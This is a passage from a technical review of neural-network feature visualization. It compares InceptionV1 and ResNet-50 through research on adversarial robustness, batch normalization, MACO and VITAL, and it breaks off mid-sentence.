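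Adversarial training first perturbs each batch of photographs by taking a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, staying within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the originals. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed photographs. A non-robust feature helps a network trained this way very little, because the perturbations can keep reversing it.

Ilyas and colleagues use a simple model to show what this does to the gradient. Images of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best ordinary classifier takes the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$, so the gradient of its score with respect to the image is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ magnifies directions in which images vary little. Adversarial training replaces $\Sigma$ with

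$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the allowed perturbation grows. The extra terms put a floor under the variances, which limits the magnification.

For example, suppose images vary a lot along a coarse pattern and very little along a fine one, and both patterns separate the classes equally well relative to the variation along each.

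| | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Class mean $\mu$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Gradient after ordinary training | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient after adversarial training, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary gradient multiplied by the variance | 1 | 0.1 |

Gradient ascent on the ordinary classifier adds ten times as much of the fine pattern as of the coarse one, even though the class means differ a tenth as much along the fine pattern. Photographs also vary less at fine scales than at coarse ones, so the same effect could produce high-frequency noise in real networks. Yosinski and colleagues suspected a similar imbalance in the weights of second-layer units.

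Under plain gradient ascent, the Fourier parameterization multiplies the gradient at each frequency by $s(f)^2$, which is proportional to the variance of photographs at that frequency. This is roughly the last row of the table. In this linear model, adversarial training and the Fourier parameterization correct the same imbalance, the first by changing the weights and the second by changing the optimizer's steps. Real networks aren't linear, so the correction would be less exact. But if the model is roughly right, the 2017 recipe should already hide much of any difference in robustness between architectures.

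### Visualizing robust ResNets

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested how adversarial training affects feature visualization. They trained ResNet-50s to be robust to perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon = 3$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224×224 color image, changes each value by less than 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness levels.

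The researchers then optimized images for individual units in the last layer before the class scores. Each run started from noise or a photograph and took 200 gradient steps. They used no penalties, transformations or Fourier parameterization.

On the standard ResNet-50, optimization easily raised a unit's activation, but the resulting images often looked much like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. On the robust ResNet-50, it produced recognizable features, and a given unit produced the same kind of feature from every starting image. The photographs that activated the units most strongly showed the same features, so the features were not just products of the optimization. Engstrom and colleagues could add a feature such as stripes to a photograph while keeping its content by stopping the optimization early.

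This is the strongest intervention in the literature because it changed only the weights and kept the architecture and visualization method the same. It shows that a ResNet-50 can give readable images even without the kind of image prior that Zimmermann and colleagues used.

Engstrom and colleagues also compared their robust ResNet's images with regularized images from the same late position in InceptionV1 and VGG16, and judged the ResNet's to be much clearer. But InceptionV1's images are worst in its last layers, so the result doesn't show that a robust ResNet would produce clearer images than InceptionV1 in the middle layers, where InceptionV1's visualizations are best known.

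Adversarial training greatly reduced the network's accuracy. The table shows the share of test photographs that each network classified correctly before and after an adversary perturbed the photographs with $\varepsilon = 3$.

| Network | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, perturbed | Restricted ImageNet, original | Restricted ImageNet, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 73.4% | 0.35% | 98.2% | 2.2% |
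| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.13% | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 35.2% | 92.4% | 81.9% |

The robust ResNet-50 is 18 points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard one, so the two differ in more than robustness. A stricter comparison would add a standard ResNet-50 with about 58% accuracy, for instance one whose training stopped early. If its visualizations were still noisy, lower accuracy couldn't explain the improvement.

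Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that a single gradient from an adversarially trained network already follows edges and other visible features of a photograph. Santurkar, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images, filled in missing regions and sharpened low-resolution pictures, all by maximizing the class scores of one robust classifier.

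### A test with style transfer

An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues led Nakano to ask whether robustness could also explain why VGG does so well at style transfer. The experiment used a ResNet-50 to make the mislabeled training set, then trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from this set were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the ResNet-50. VGG learned far less than the others. Nakano suggested that VGG is worse at picking up non-robust features, so the features that style transfer matches in VGG are ones people can see.

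As Nakano points out, this training set contains only the non-robust features that ResNet-50 uses. VGG may use different ones. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that perturbations made for VGG-16 and VGG-19 fooled other architectures unusually well, while perturbations made for a later Inception network often failed on VGG. So VGG seems to have non-robust features, and other networks seem to share many of them.

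Nakano tested the idea by running style transfer on VGG-19, a standard ResNet-50 and the robust ResNet-50 from Engstrom and colleagues. He tried several settings for each network and image and picked the best results by eye. The robust ResNet's results were much better than the standard one's and, at first glance, as good as VGG-19's.

On closer inspection, the robust ResNet's pictures were slightly noisier than VGG-19's. When the optimization started from noise, the ResNet's pictures had severe artifacts and VGG-19's had mild ones. Nakano suspected that the cause was uneven overlap in the ResNet's strided convolutions, or its max pooling. The comparison favored VGG-19, because he had replaced its max pooling with average pooling, as is common in style transfer, but left the ResNet's in place. Either way, robust training seems not to remove all the noise from downsampling.

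Nakano concluded that robustness may be sufficient for good style transfer but not necessary. In earlier measurements, VGG was only slightly more robust than ResNets, and AlexNet, which was not known for good style transfer, was more robust than VGG. He also suggested that robust training might hide the real reason other architectures fail. Later experiments by Wang and colleagues support this caution, since a ResNet-50 with random weights has learned no non-robust features but still fails at style transfer.

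### The robustness of individual layers

In a reply to Nakano, Ilyas and colleagues questioned both of these observations about AlexNet and VGG. They found that style transfer does work with AlexNet if it uses a few early layers, although checkerboard patterns appear. They also argued that the robustness of a network's predictions is the wrong thing to measure, because style transfer uses the activations of particular layers. For a layer $f$, they defined

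$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \|f(x') - f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2}\big[\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are random photographs and $x'$ can be any image within a small distance of $x_1$. The numerator is the most that a small perturbation can change the layer's output. The denominator is the typical difference between two photographs, which makes layers with different scales comparable. A low value means a robust layer. If $R(f)$ were 1, an invisible perturbation could change the layer's output as much as switching to another photograph.

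In a comparison of the first four layers of VGG16, AlexNet, a standard ResNet-50 and a robust ResNet-50, the VGG16 and AlexNet layers were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet, even though the full VGG16 and AlexNet networks are easy to fool.

Style transfer with a single layer for the style loss gave better results when that layer was robust. VGG and AlexNet worked with early layers and failed with later, non-robust ones, while the robust ResNet transferred some style even with its last layer. The ResNet result is important because the pattern in VGG and AlexNet could also have arisen because early layers detect simpler textures than late ones. The choice of network for the content loss hardly mattered, and even a standard ResNet worked.

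Differences in robustness between layers may also resolve an apparent conflict about VGG. Olah reportedly said that VGG can be visualized without an image prior, but the late-layer images that Engstrom and colleagues made from VGG16 were hard to recognize even with random shifts and rotations. Both could be true if VGG's early layers are robust and its late layers are not.

Ilyas and colleagues did not measure InceptionV1. If robustness explains its reputation for good feature visualizations, $R(f)$ should be clearly lower in its middle layers, which produce its best images, than at similar points in a standard ResNet-50. Measuring this requires no new training. For feature visualization, it would also make sense to measure single channels, because a layer average can hide a few very sensitive ones.

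### Whether InceptionV1 is naturally more robust

The best available comparison measures the robustness of networks' predictions. Su and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers, including InceptionV1, by searching for the smallest perturbation that made a network assign a photograph to a randomly chosen wrong class. They used 1,000 photographs and several kinds of attack. AlexNet was the most robust. Networks from the same family were similarly robust, though by one measure deeper ResNet and Inception networks were slightly more robust than shallower ones. This is another reason to doubt that depth alone is the problem.

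More accurate networks tended to be easier to fool. Su and colleagues fitted this trend to six networks that offered the best combinations of accuracy and robustness:

$$d = \big[\,2.9 \ln(\text{error rate}) + 6.2\,\big] \times 10^{-2}$$

where $d$ is the largest change to any pixel value in the smallest successful perturbation. InceptionV1 had an error rate of 30.2% and the 50-layer ResNet one of 24.4%, which would give values of about 0.027 and 0.021. So the trend alone would make InceptionV1 somewhat more robust, simply because it is less accurate.

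However, neither network is among the six. InceptionV1's absence implies that at least one other network was more accurate and at least as robust, so InceptionV1 is not unusually robust for its accuracy. VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are slightly more accurate than InceptionV1, are among the six.

Su and colleagues also seem to have tested different networks from those usually compared. They took InceptionV1's accuracy from TF-Slim, whose version has batch normalization, unlike the network used for the famous feature visualizations. Their ResNets were the V2 versions rather than the originals.

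Other measurements don't show a consistent advantage for networks without residual connections. In the table from Engstrom and colleagues, VGG16 does slightly better than the standard ResNet-50 on perturbed ImageNet photographs but worse on Restricted ImageNet. The ImageNet scores are so close to zero that they are weak evidence about either network.

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using smaller perturbations. The table shows how often the correct class was among each network's top five predictions.

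| Network | Batch normalization | Original photographs | Perturbed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 79.1% | 39.1% |
| VGG-16 | No | 90.4% | 32.8% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 91.5% | 22.0% |
| VGG-19 | No | 90.9% | 34.2% |
| VGG-19 | Yes | 91.8% | 24.5% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 88.7% | 31.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 92.0% | 34.8% |

ResNet18 is nearly as robust as the ordinary VGG-16 and clearly more robust than VGG-16 with batch normalization. If prediction robustness determined how noisy optimized images are, ResNet18's images would be about as clean as VGG-16's, and DenseNet-121's slightly cleaner.

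Galloway and colleagues didn't include InceptionV1 in this comparison, and nobody seems to have published a later one with both the original InceptionV1 and the original ResNet-50, so the claim that InceptionV1 is naturally more robust is untested for these two networks. Even if it is true, natural differences in robustness are small compared with the effect of adversarial training, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on perturbed ImageNet photographs from 0.13% to 35.2%.

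Small differences in robustness might still matter. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only very small perturbations so that it stays accurate. Its gradients had visible structure, and training against larger perturbations increased that structure. So a network may give better images with much less robustness than the ResNet from Engstrom and colleagues, though how much it needs is unknown.

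### Batch normalization

Batch normalization may be one reason some networks are naturally less robust than others. Galloway and colleagues tested four sizes of VGG on ImageNet, each with and without batch normalization (see the table). In all four, batch normalization lowered accuracy on perturbed photographs by 8.5 to 11 points, while slightly raising it on the originals. ResNet-50 has batch normalization after every convolution, and the original InceptionV1 almost certainly has none, so this difference could make ResNet-50 less robust and its optimized images noisier.

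On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues also compared a small VGG with a wide 28-layer ResNet. Batch normalization lowered the VGG's accuracy on perturbed images from 52.9% to 35.7%. The ResNet's accuracy was 14.9% with batch normalization and 20.3% with a special initialization that reduces the need for normalization. The gap between the VGG and the ResNet was much larger than the effect of batch normalization within the ResNet. The two networks differ in depth, width and accuracy on unperturbed images as well as in residual connections, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the gap between them.

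Researchers disagree about why batch normalization makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Galloway and colleagues argue that it discards information about the average and spread of the activations, which makes it harder for a network to preserve distances between images. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) instead attributes the vulnerability to the statistics that a network stores during training and uses afterward. These statistics describe the activations for ordinary photographs, and an adversarial perturbation shifts the activations away from them. An optimized image is usually much less like a photograph than an adversarial example is, so its activations may fit the stored statistics even worse.

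During feature visualization, each batch normalization layer's statistics are fixed, so the layer only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. A network without the layer could do the same with different weights in the previous convolution. Any extra noise must therefore come from the numbers the network learned or stored in training, not from the presence of the layer.

Batch normalization doesn't rule out good images. The robust ResNet-50 uses it, as does the network without residual connections that Wang and colleagues found much better at style transfer. But batch normalization could make ordinary training more likely to produce noisy gradients. Researchers could test this directly by optimizing images for the VGG networks with and without batch normalization, since trained versions of both are freely available. They could run a similar test on the two versions of InceptionV1,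 the network most central to the question, though these may also differ in how they were trained.

### Why robust networks have readable gradients

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more precise account of what robust training changes. Most arrays of pixels look like static, and photographs occupy only a small part of the space of all possible images, which they treat as a curved surface, or manifold. A small change to a photograph either stays on this surface, as when an ear changes shape slightly, or leaves it, as when pixel-scale noise is added. The gradient splits in the same way into on-manifold and off-manifold parts.

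They call a network off-manifold robust if random noise that leaves the surface changes its output much less than random noise in general does. For very small noise, this is the same as having a gradient that lies mostly on the surface. If $u$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then $f(x+u) - f(x) \approx \nabla f \cdot u$, and the average of its square is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$. Keeping only the off-manifold part of the noise gives $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$. The ratio of the two is

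$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. A value near 0 means that following the gradient makes the image change in ways that photographs do.

Robust training doesn't explicitly favor any direction, so it isn't obvious why it should lower $\rho$. Srinivas and colleagues explain this using a simpler kind of robust training, which adds a penalty on gradient size to the usual loss. The network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart, so reducing it makes predictions worse. Off-manifold sensitivity contributes nothing to accuracy on photographs, so the network can reduce it without losing accuracy there.

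Their measurements on ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To judge how natural a gradient looked, they compared it with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the image to make it more typical of its class. As they strengthened the robust training, the networks went through three regimes:

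- With weak robust training, accuracy was high, but the networks were still sensitive to off-manifold noise and their gradients looked noisy.
- With moderate robust training, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Gradients looked most natural here.
- With excessive robust training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the gradients looked less natural again.

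Total robustness may therefore be the wrong thing to compare between architectures, because two networks could be equally easy to fool and still differ in how much of their gradient points off the surface. Such a difference might explain why people recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's, although Feather and colleagues found the two networks about equally robust. Nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for either network, or compared it between InceptionV1 and ResNet-50.

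The theory has gaps when applied to feature visualization. It covers small changes to photographs, but feature visualization usually starts from noise, far from the data manifold. Engstrom and colleagues found that the benefits of robust training extend well beyond the small perturbations used in training, but the theory doesn't explain why. The measurements also cover only class outputs, not single units. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

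### What a robust network's images reveal about a standard one

Clear images from a robust ResNet may not show what a standard ResNet has learned, because adversarial training changes what the network learns. Channel 143 of a layer in one network has no particular connection to channel 143 of the same layer in the other. The robust network's images also leave out non-robust features by design, and the results from the mislabeled training sets suggest that standard networks get much of their accuracy from those features.

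However, the two kinds of feature may be closely related. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of recognizable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the clear image of a dog from a robust network would show the larger pattern whose fragments activate a standard network's unit. That would be a useful hint about the standard network, but it wouldn't show which fragments the unit needs or how small a change would activate it.

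A researcher could check such a hint by first matching units between the robust and standard networks by how similarly they respond to a large set of photographs, then testing whether the robust unit's optimized image strongly activates the matching unit in the standard network. A strong response would show that the standard unit detects the pattern in that image, though it could also detect others.

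Readable images don't prove that a robust network's visual processing resembles that of people. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims of such a resemblance rested mostly on looking at visualizations. To test the claim, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust classifiers to favor different classes, and asked 60 participants to choose between the two classes (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026).

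Each of the four robust classifiers agreed with participants about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average had to be near 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and only one could match a participant's answer. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So even if a robust network gives a clear picture of a lion, it may not distinguish lions from golden retrievers the way people do.

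## Visualization methods tuned to one network

Adversarial training improves optimized images by changing a network's weights, but several groups have improved them by changing only the optimization. Their results partly support the view that InceptionV1 has no special property, and that the 2017 recipe suits it because the recipe's developers demonstrated it on that network and presumably tuned it to match.

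The earliest evidence comes from style transfer. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) noted that almost everyone used VGG for this task because attempts with other architectures turned out badly. One explanation was that VGG is large enough to keep information that other networks discard. Another was that other networks shrink their grids more aggressively and lose spatial detail. Mordvintsev and colleagues suspected that checkerboard patterns in the gradient also contributed. If the gradient is the problem, a better optimizer can compensate for it, but it can't recover information that the activations no longer contain.

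InceptionV1 is the network best known for clean feature visualizations, but it had done badly at the related task of style transfer. "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" got good style transfer from it without changing the network or the objective, by optimizing rescaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels and applying random transformations at each step.

The example redraws a photograph of Big Ben in the style of *The Starry Night*. Optimizing pixels directly again made the result clearly worse, and removing the transformations as well left visible checkerboard patterns. The comparison was made by eye on one pair of pictures, but every run used the same weights and losses, so the difference must come from the optimization.

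The example is limited evidence about ResNets. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so the same change might not be enough for ResNet-50. The losses also used absolute differences between activations, whereas the usual style loss squares them. Squaring gives a few very large activations more influence, a problem that Wang and colleagues identified in ResNets and addressed by smoothing the activations. In style transfer, a change of method has closed the gap for both kinds of network.

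### Fixing the amount of fine detail

For feature visualization, the best-known attempt to make the method work on newer networks is MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimization. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, start from the same Fourier coefficients as the 2017 recipe. Each coefficient is a complex number, which they write as $z = re^{i\varphi}$. The magnitude $r$ is the strength of a wave, and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes and optimizes the phases:

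1. Average the magnitude at each frequency over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. This needs doing only once.
2. Combine these magnitudes with random phases, and convert the result to pixels.
3. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, then crop a random part of the image, on average 25% of it, and enlarge the crop.
4. Run the crop through the network and compute the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the phases.
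5. Adjust the phases and return to the conversion to pixels, for 256 steps in total.

If $\tau$ is the random noise and cropping and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, the goal is

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \Big[ a_i\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big]$$

Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly from phase. Fixing them also halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need to choose a penalty weight.

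The 2017 recipe only slows the growth of fine detail, whereas MACO rules out most images altogether, so the best image under MACO can differ from the best image without it. The share of an image's energy above a given frequency, $H(x)$, is also essentially the same for every MACO image from every network. A gradient full of high frequencies can rearrange the fine detail but can't add to it. Comparing MACO images therefore can't reveal whether one architecture produces more high-frequency noise than another, only whether the arrangement is recognizable.

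Fel and colleagues were responding to a measurement on a vision transformer. They used the Fourier parameterization to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the images' Fourier magnitudes. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers report not seeing this in older networks such as VGG.

They conjecture that the rescaling stops working when a network is too deep, which lets high frequencies through. But a vision transformer differs from VGG in many ways besides depth, and they give no spectra for ResNets of different depths or for InceptionV1. The measurement is consistent with how preconditioning works. Rescaling shrinks the steps at each frequency by a fixed factor, so a gradient with enough high-frequency energy will overwhelm it, whatever the source of that energy. Steeper rescaling might therefore be enough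 for some networks, and one could tune the steepness separately for each architecture.

### Scores for MACO

To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues made 500 images per network, each for a different ImageNet class, and calculated three scores:

- Plausibility is the distance between an image and photographs of its class, measured in the activations of the network's intermediate layers.
- FID, a standard measure for image generators, compares the whole set of images with photographs, using the last layer of Inception-v3.
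- Transferability is how often a different classifier assigns the image to the intended class.

Lower is better for the first two. The pixel-based method used the same ten transformations as the Fourier method.

| Score | Network | MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | ResNetV2 | 1248 | 1837 | 1933 |
| Plausibility | Vision transformer | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 |
| FID | ResNetV2 | 312.66 | 318.15 | 346.41 |
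| FID | Vision transformer | 241.68 | 257.81 | 268.59 |
| Transfer to VGG16 | ResNetV2 | 90% | 20% | Not reported |
| Transfer to VGG16 | Vision transformer | 50% | 30% | Not reported |

The transfer scores for ResNetV2 are the most impressive. VGG16 has different weights and a different architecture, so it should not respond to patterns that work only because of a flaw in the ResNet. It recognized 90% of the MACO images but only 20% of the Fourier images. The two methods' FID scores for ResNetV2 differ by less than 2%.

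It is less clear that the fixed magnitudes deserve the credit. Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one at a time on FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes. (The plausibility scores here are not on the same scale as those above.)

| Method | Plausibility | FID | Logit of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed magnitudes, noise and crops | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Fixed magnitudes and noise | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
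| Fixed magnitudes only | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with the usual transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier only | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Fixing the magnitudes alone gave slightly better plausibility but slightly worse FID than the plain Fourier method. Most of MACO's gain came from the noise and crops. The table has no row for the Fourier method with MACO's noise and crops, so it doesn't show how well that method would do with better transformations. Fel and colleagues ran the Fourier method with the ten standard transformations from the Lucid library on every network. They assert that it fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations are applied, but they give no figures for this.

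### A study with 174 participants

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict what a network responds to. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and guessed which copy the network would favor. One square covered the part that mattered most for a certain class, and the other covered a different object or a different part of the same one. Before choosing, most participants saw four optimized images for the class. The study covered 19 classes, including broccoli, llama and computer mouse, on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

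The researchers recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. They split participants among four conditions: the 2017 method, MACO, MACO with a mask that fades out the parts of the image the optimizer changed least, and no optimized images at all. Compared with no images, MACO with the mask roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and MACO without it multiplied them by 2.5. Both versions were significantly better than the 2017 method, which did not differ significantly from showing no images.

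The older images may still have helped. The published differences imply that they raised the odds of a correct answer by about 30%, an effect too small for this study to confirm or rule out.

Participants found the vision transformer significantly harder than the two convolutional networks, but ResNet50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly. If ResNets were much harder to visualize than VGG, some difference might have appeared. However, this comparison pools all four conditions, including the one with no optimized images, so it mostly measures how hard the trials were for each network.

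If some visualization methods suit some networks better than others, the benefit of switching from the 2017 method to MACO should depend on the network. Fel and colleagues fitted one statistical model that allowed for this and one that didn't. They kept the simpler model, but the two scored almost the same on the criterion they used (11,481 and 11,482). They conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and the 2017 method doesn't, but their analysis doesn't establish that MACO's advantage grows with depth.

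All the units in the study were class outputs. A participant who recognizes a hot dog in the optimized image can guess that covering the hot dog will matter, without learning anything else about the network. A group shown only the words "hot dog" might have done just as well.

### Conflicting results from the Fourier method

Fel and colleagues say the older approaches fail on large networks, and give ResNet50V2 as one example. They cite the 2017 article for the lack of interpretable images from ResNets, but that article contains no images from a ResNet, so their own example pictures are better evidence.

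Other researchers got better results from much the same method. Zhu and Cangelosi used it to produce the coherent ResNet50V2 images in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, and also applied it to MobileNet, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer. They show recognizable motifs for three classes on all four networks, such as orange and black wings for the monarch butterfly. The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries. They note that larger networks tended to give more abstract images, but they couldn't separate the effect of size from that of architecture because they tested only one transformer and three convolutional networks.

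Both groups judged their pictures by eye, and Zhu and Cangelosi had no reason to look for failures. Still, if ResNet50V2 looks unreadable in one set of pictures and readable in another, the visualization settings probably matter a lot.

MACO also doesn't seem to suit InceptionV1 especially well. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen unit responds to in it. On InceptionV1, MACO gave slightly noisier images with lower contrast than the Fourier parameterization. The researchers thought MACO was too constrained for this use and better suited to deeper networks, so they chose the Fourier method. Their version of MACO took its magnitudes from the starting photograph, so the result may not hold for images that start from noise. If it does hold, each method looks best on the kind of network its developers used to demonstrate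 it, which is what we would expect if tuning explains part of the gap.

### Matching the activations of photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, no longer try to maximize an activation. They argue that maximizing rewards repeated patterns, since a second dog's head raises the activation further. Their method makes an image whose activations are distributed like those of real photographs:

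1. Choose reference photographs. For a class, these are random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.
2. Record the activations that the references cause in each channel of a few layers.
3. Sort each channel's activations by size, for the references and for the image being optimized.
4. Change the image to reduce the squared differences between the two sorted lists, along with small penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighboring pixels.

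An image tiled with dog heads would have too many high activations in some channels, so its sorted lists would not match. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Without this weighting, an image for a unit that detects beaks might include grass, because birds often stand on grass.

The sorting step comes from work on style transfer, and VITAL resembles style transfer more than the 2017 method because its targets are activations that photographs have already caused. Sorting discards each activation's position in the image, much as a Gram matrix does, which may be why Görgün and colleagues still saw problems with complex spatial arrangements.

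The comparison of methods covered five networks. One test checked whether CLIP, which played no part in making the pictures, could identify the class each one was meant to show. The table gives the share that CLIP labeled correctly, with real photographs for comparison.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
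| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

A ResNet50 can therefore give recognizable images without adversarial training. In a study with 58 participants, people rated VITAL's images higher than those from other methods, and came closer to the correct class when describing VITAL's images in their own words.

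The scores for the older methods are hard to interpret. ResNet50 assigned only 21.3% of its Fourier images and 29.4% of its MACO images to the class that the optimizer was trying to maximize. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features that mislead the network. But it is usually easy to perturb a photograph until a network assigns it to a chosen class, so such low figures could also mean that the settings were poorly suited to ResNet50. On DenseNet121, the Fourier method beat MACO on this measure, 15.5% to 9.2%, and it had the better FID on three of the five networks, so neither method is clearly better for modern architectures in general. The study didn't test InceptionV1 or VGG, so it can't show whether VITAL closes the gap with them.

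Not all recent work uses such strong priors. *SALVE*, from December 2025, adds only random transformations to its simple pixel penalties.

### The cost of a stronger prior

A visualization method can make its images realistic by adding detail that doesn't come from the network under study. The clearest example is a method that uses a trained image generator. If the optimizer can choose only among the generator's outputs, the result will look like a photograph even if the network contributes little, and it is hard to tell which details came from the network and which from the generator. Fel and colleagues excluded methods with learned generators from their comparison for this reason.

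MACO's prior is much weaker, since average magnitudes contain no information about any particular class, but it still excludes images that might be informative. A unit that detects fine, regular stripes would respond most to an image with its energy concentrated at a few frequencies, which MACO doesn't allow. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, and that such an image could score worse on their measures. They also acknowledge that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network. In their test on FlexiViT, adding noise and crops made images more plausible but reduced the class logit from 11.7 to 5.05.

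VITAL's reference photographs supply much more. An image for "candle" copies the activation statistics of real candle photographs, so it may look like a candle partly because they do. The network still has some influence, because features it discards early can't appear in the statistics. Running VITAL on a network with random weights would be a useful control. Style transfer works on a VGG-19 with random weights, so VITAL, which matches similar statistics, might also produce recognizable candles from an untrained network. If it did, good images from a trained ResNet would be weak evidence of what that ResNet had learned.

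The strength of the prior also affects what can be inferred about the gap between architectures when a new method produces better images. Suppose a weak prior is enough for readable images on InceptionV1, but ResNet-50 needs a strong one even after careful tuning. The new method would make ResNet-50's visualizations readable, but it would not explain why ResNet-50 needs a stronger prior.

### Whether networks process optimized images like photographs

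Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show that a clean image can be misleading. They altered an InceptionV1 so that the optimized images for its output units showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs barely changed. They also made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 give nearly identical images with no loss of accuracy. Someone who controls a network of either architecture can therefore make its visualizations look like almost anything.

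Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for ordinary networks, which have had no such tampering. They optimized images for the classes of an unmodified InceptionV1 and measured, in every layer, how well the resulting activations correlated with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

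The optimized images had similarity scores of about 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations for an optimized image of a cat were no closer to those for a photograph of a cat than to those for a photograph of an airplane or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. So even the network best known for feature visualization processes optimized images differently from photographs of the same class through most of its layers.

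A low score in the earliest layers matters little, since an image can have the wrong colors and textures and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues worry more about low scores in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. But they tested only images for class outputs. InceptionV1's best images come from units in the middle layers, and those might score higher. They recommend the check for any new method. Running it on ResNet-50 as well would show whether the network also processes noisier images more unusually.

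They also prove a limit on what any method that maximizes activation can guarantee. Suppose someone knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and wants to predict its activation for a new photograph. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Without strong further assumptions about the unit, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error, because many different functions share the same highest and lowest points. This is a worst-case limit, and real units may be much more predictable. But the limit applies to InceptionV1 as much as to ResNet-50, and making the image more realistic doesn't remove it.

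### A fair comparison

To find out how much of the gap comes from tuning, someone would have to give each network the same tuning effort. Let $S(n, m)$ be the quality of the images from network $n$ under the settings that work best for network $m$. With $I$ for InceptionV1 and $R$ for ResNet-50, the gap that people see when they run InceptionV1's settings on both networks is

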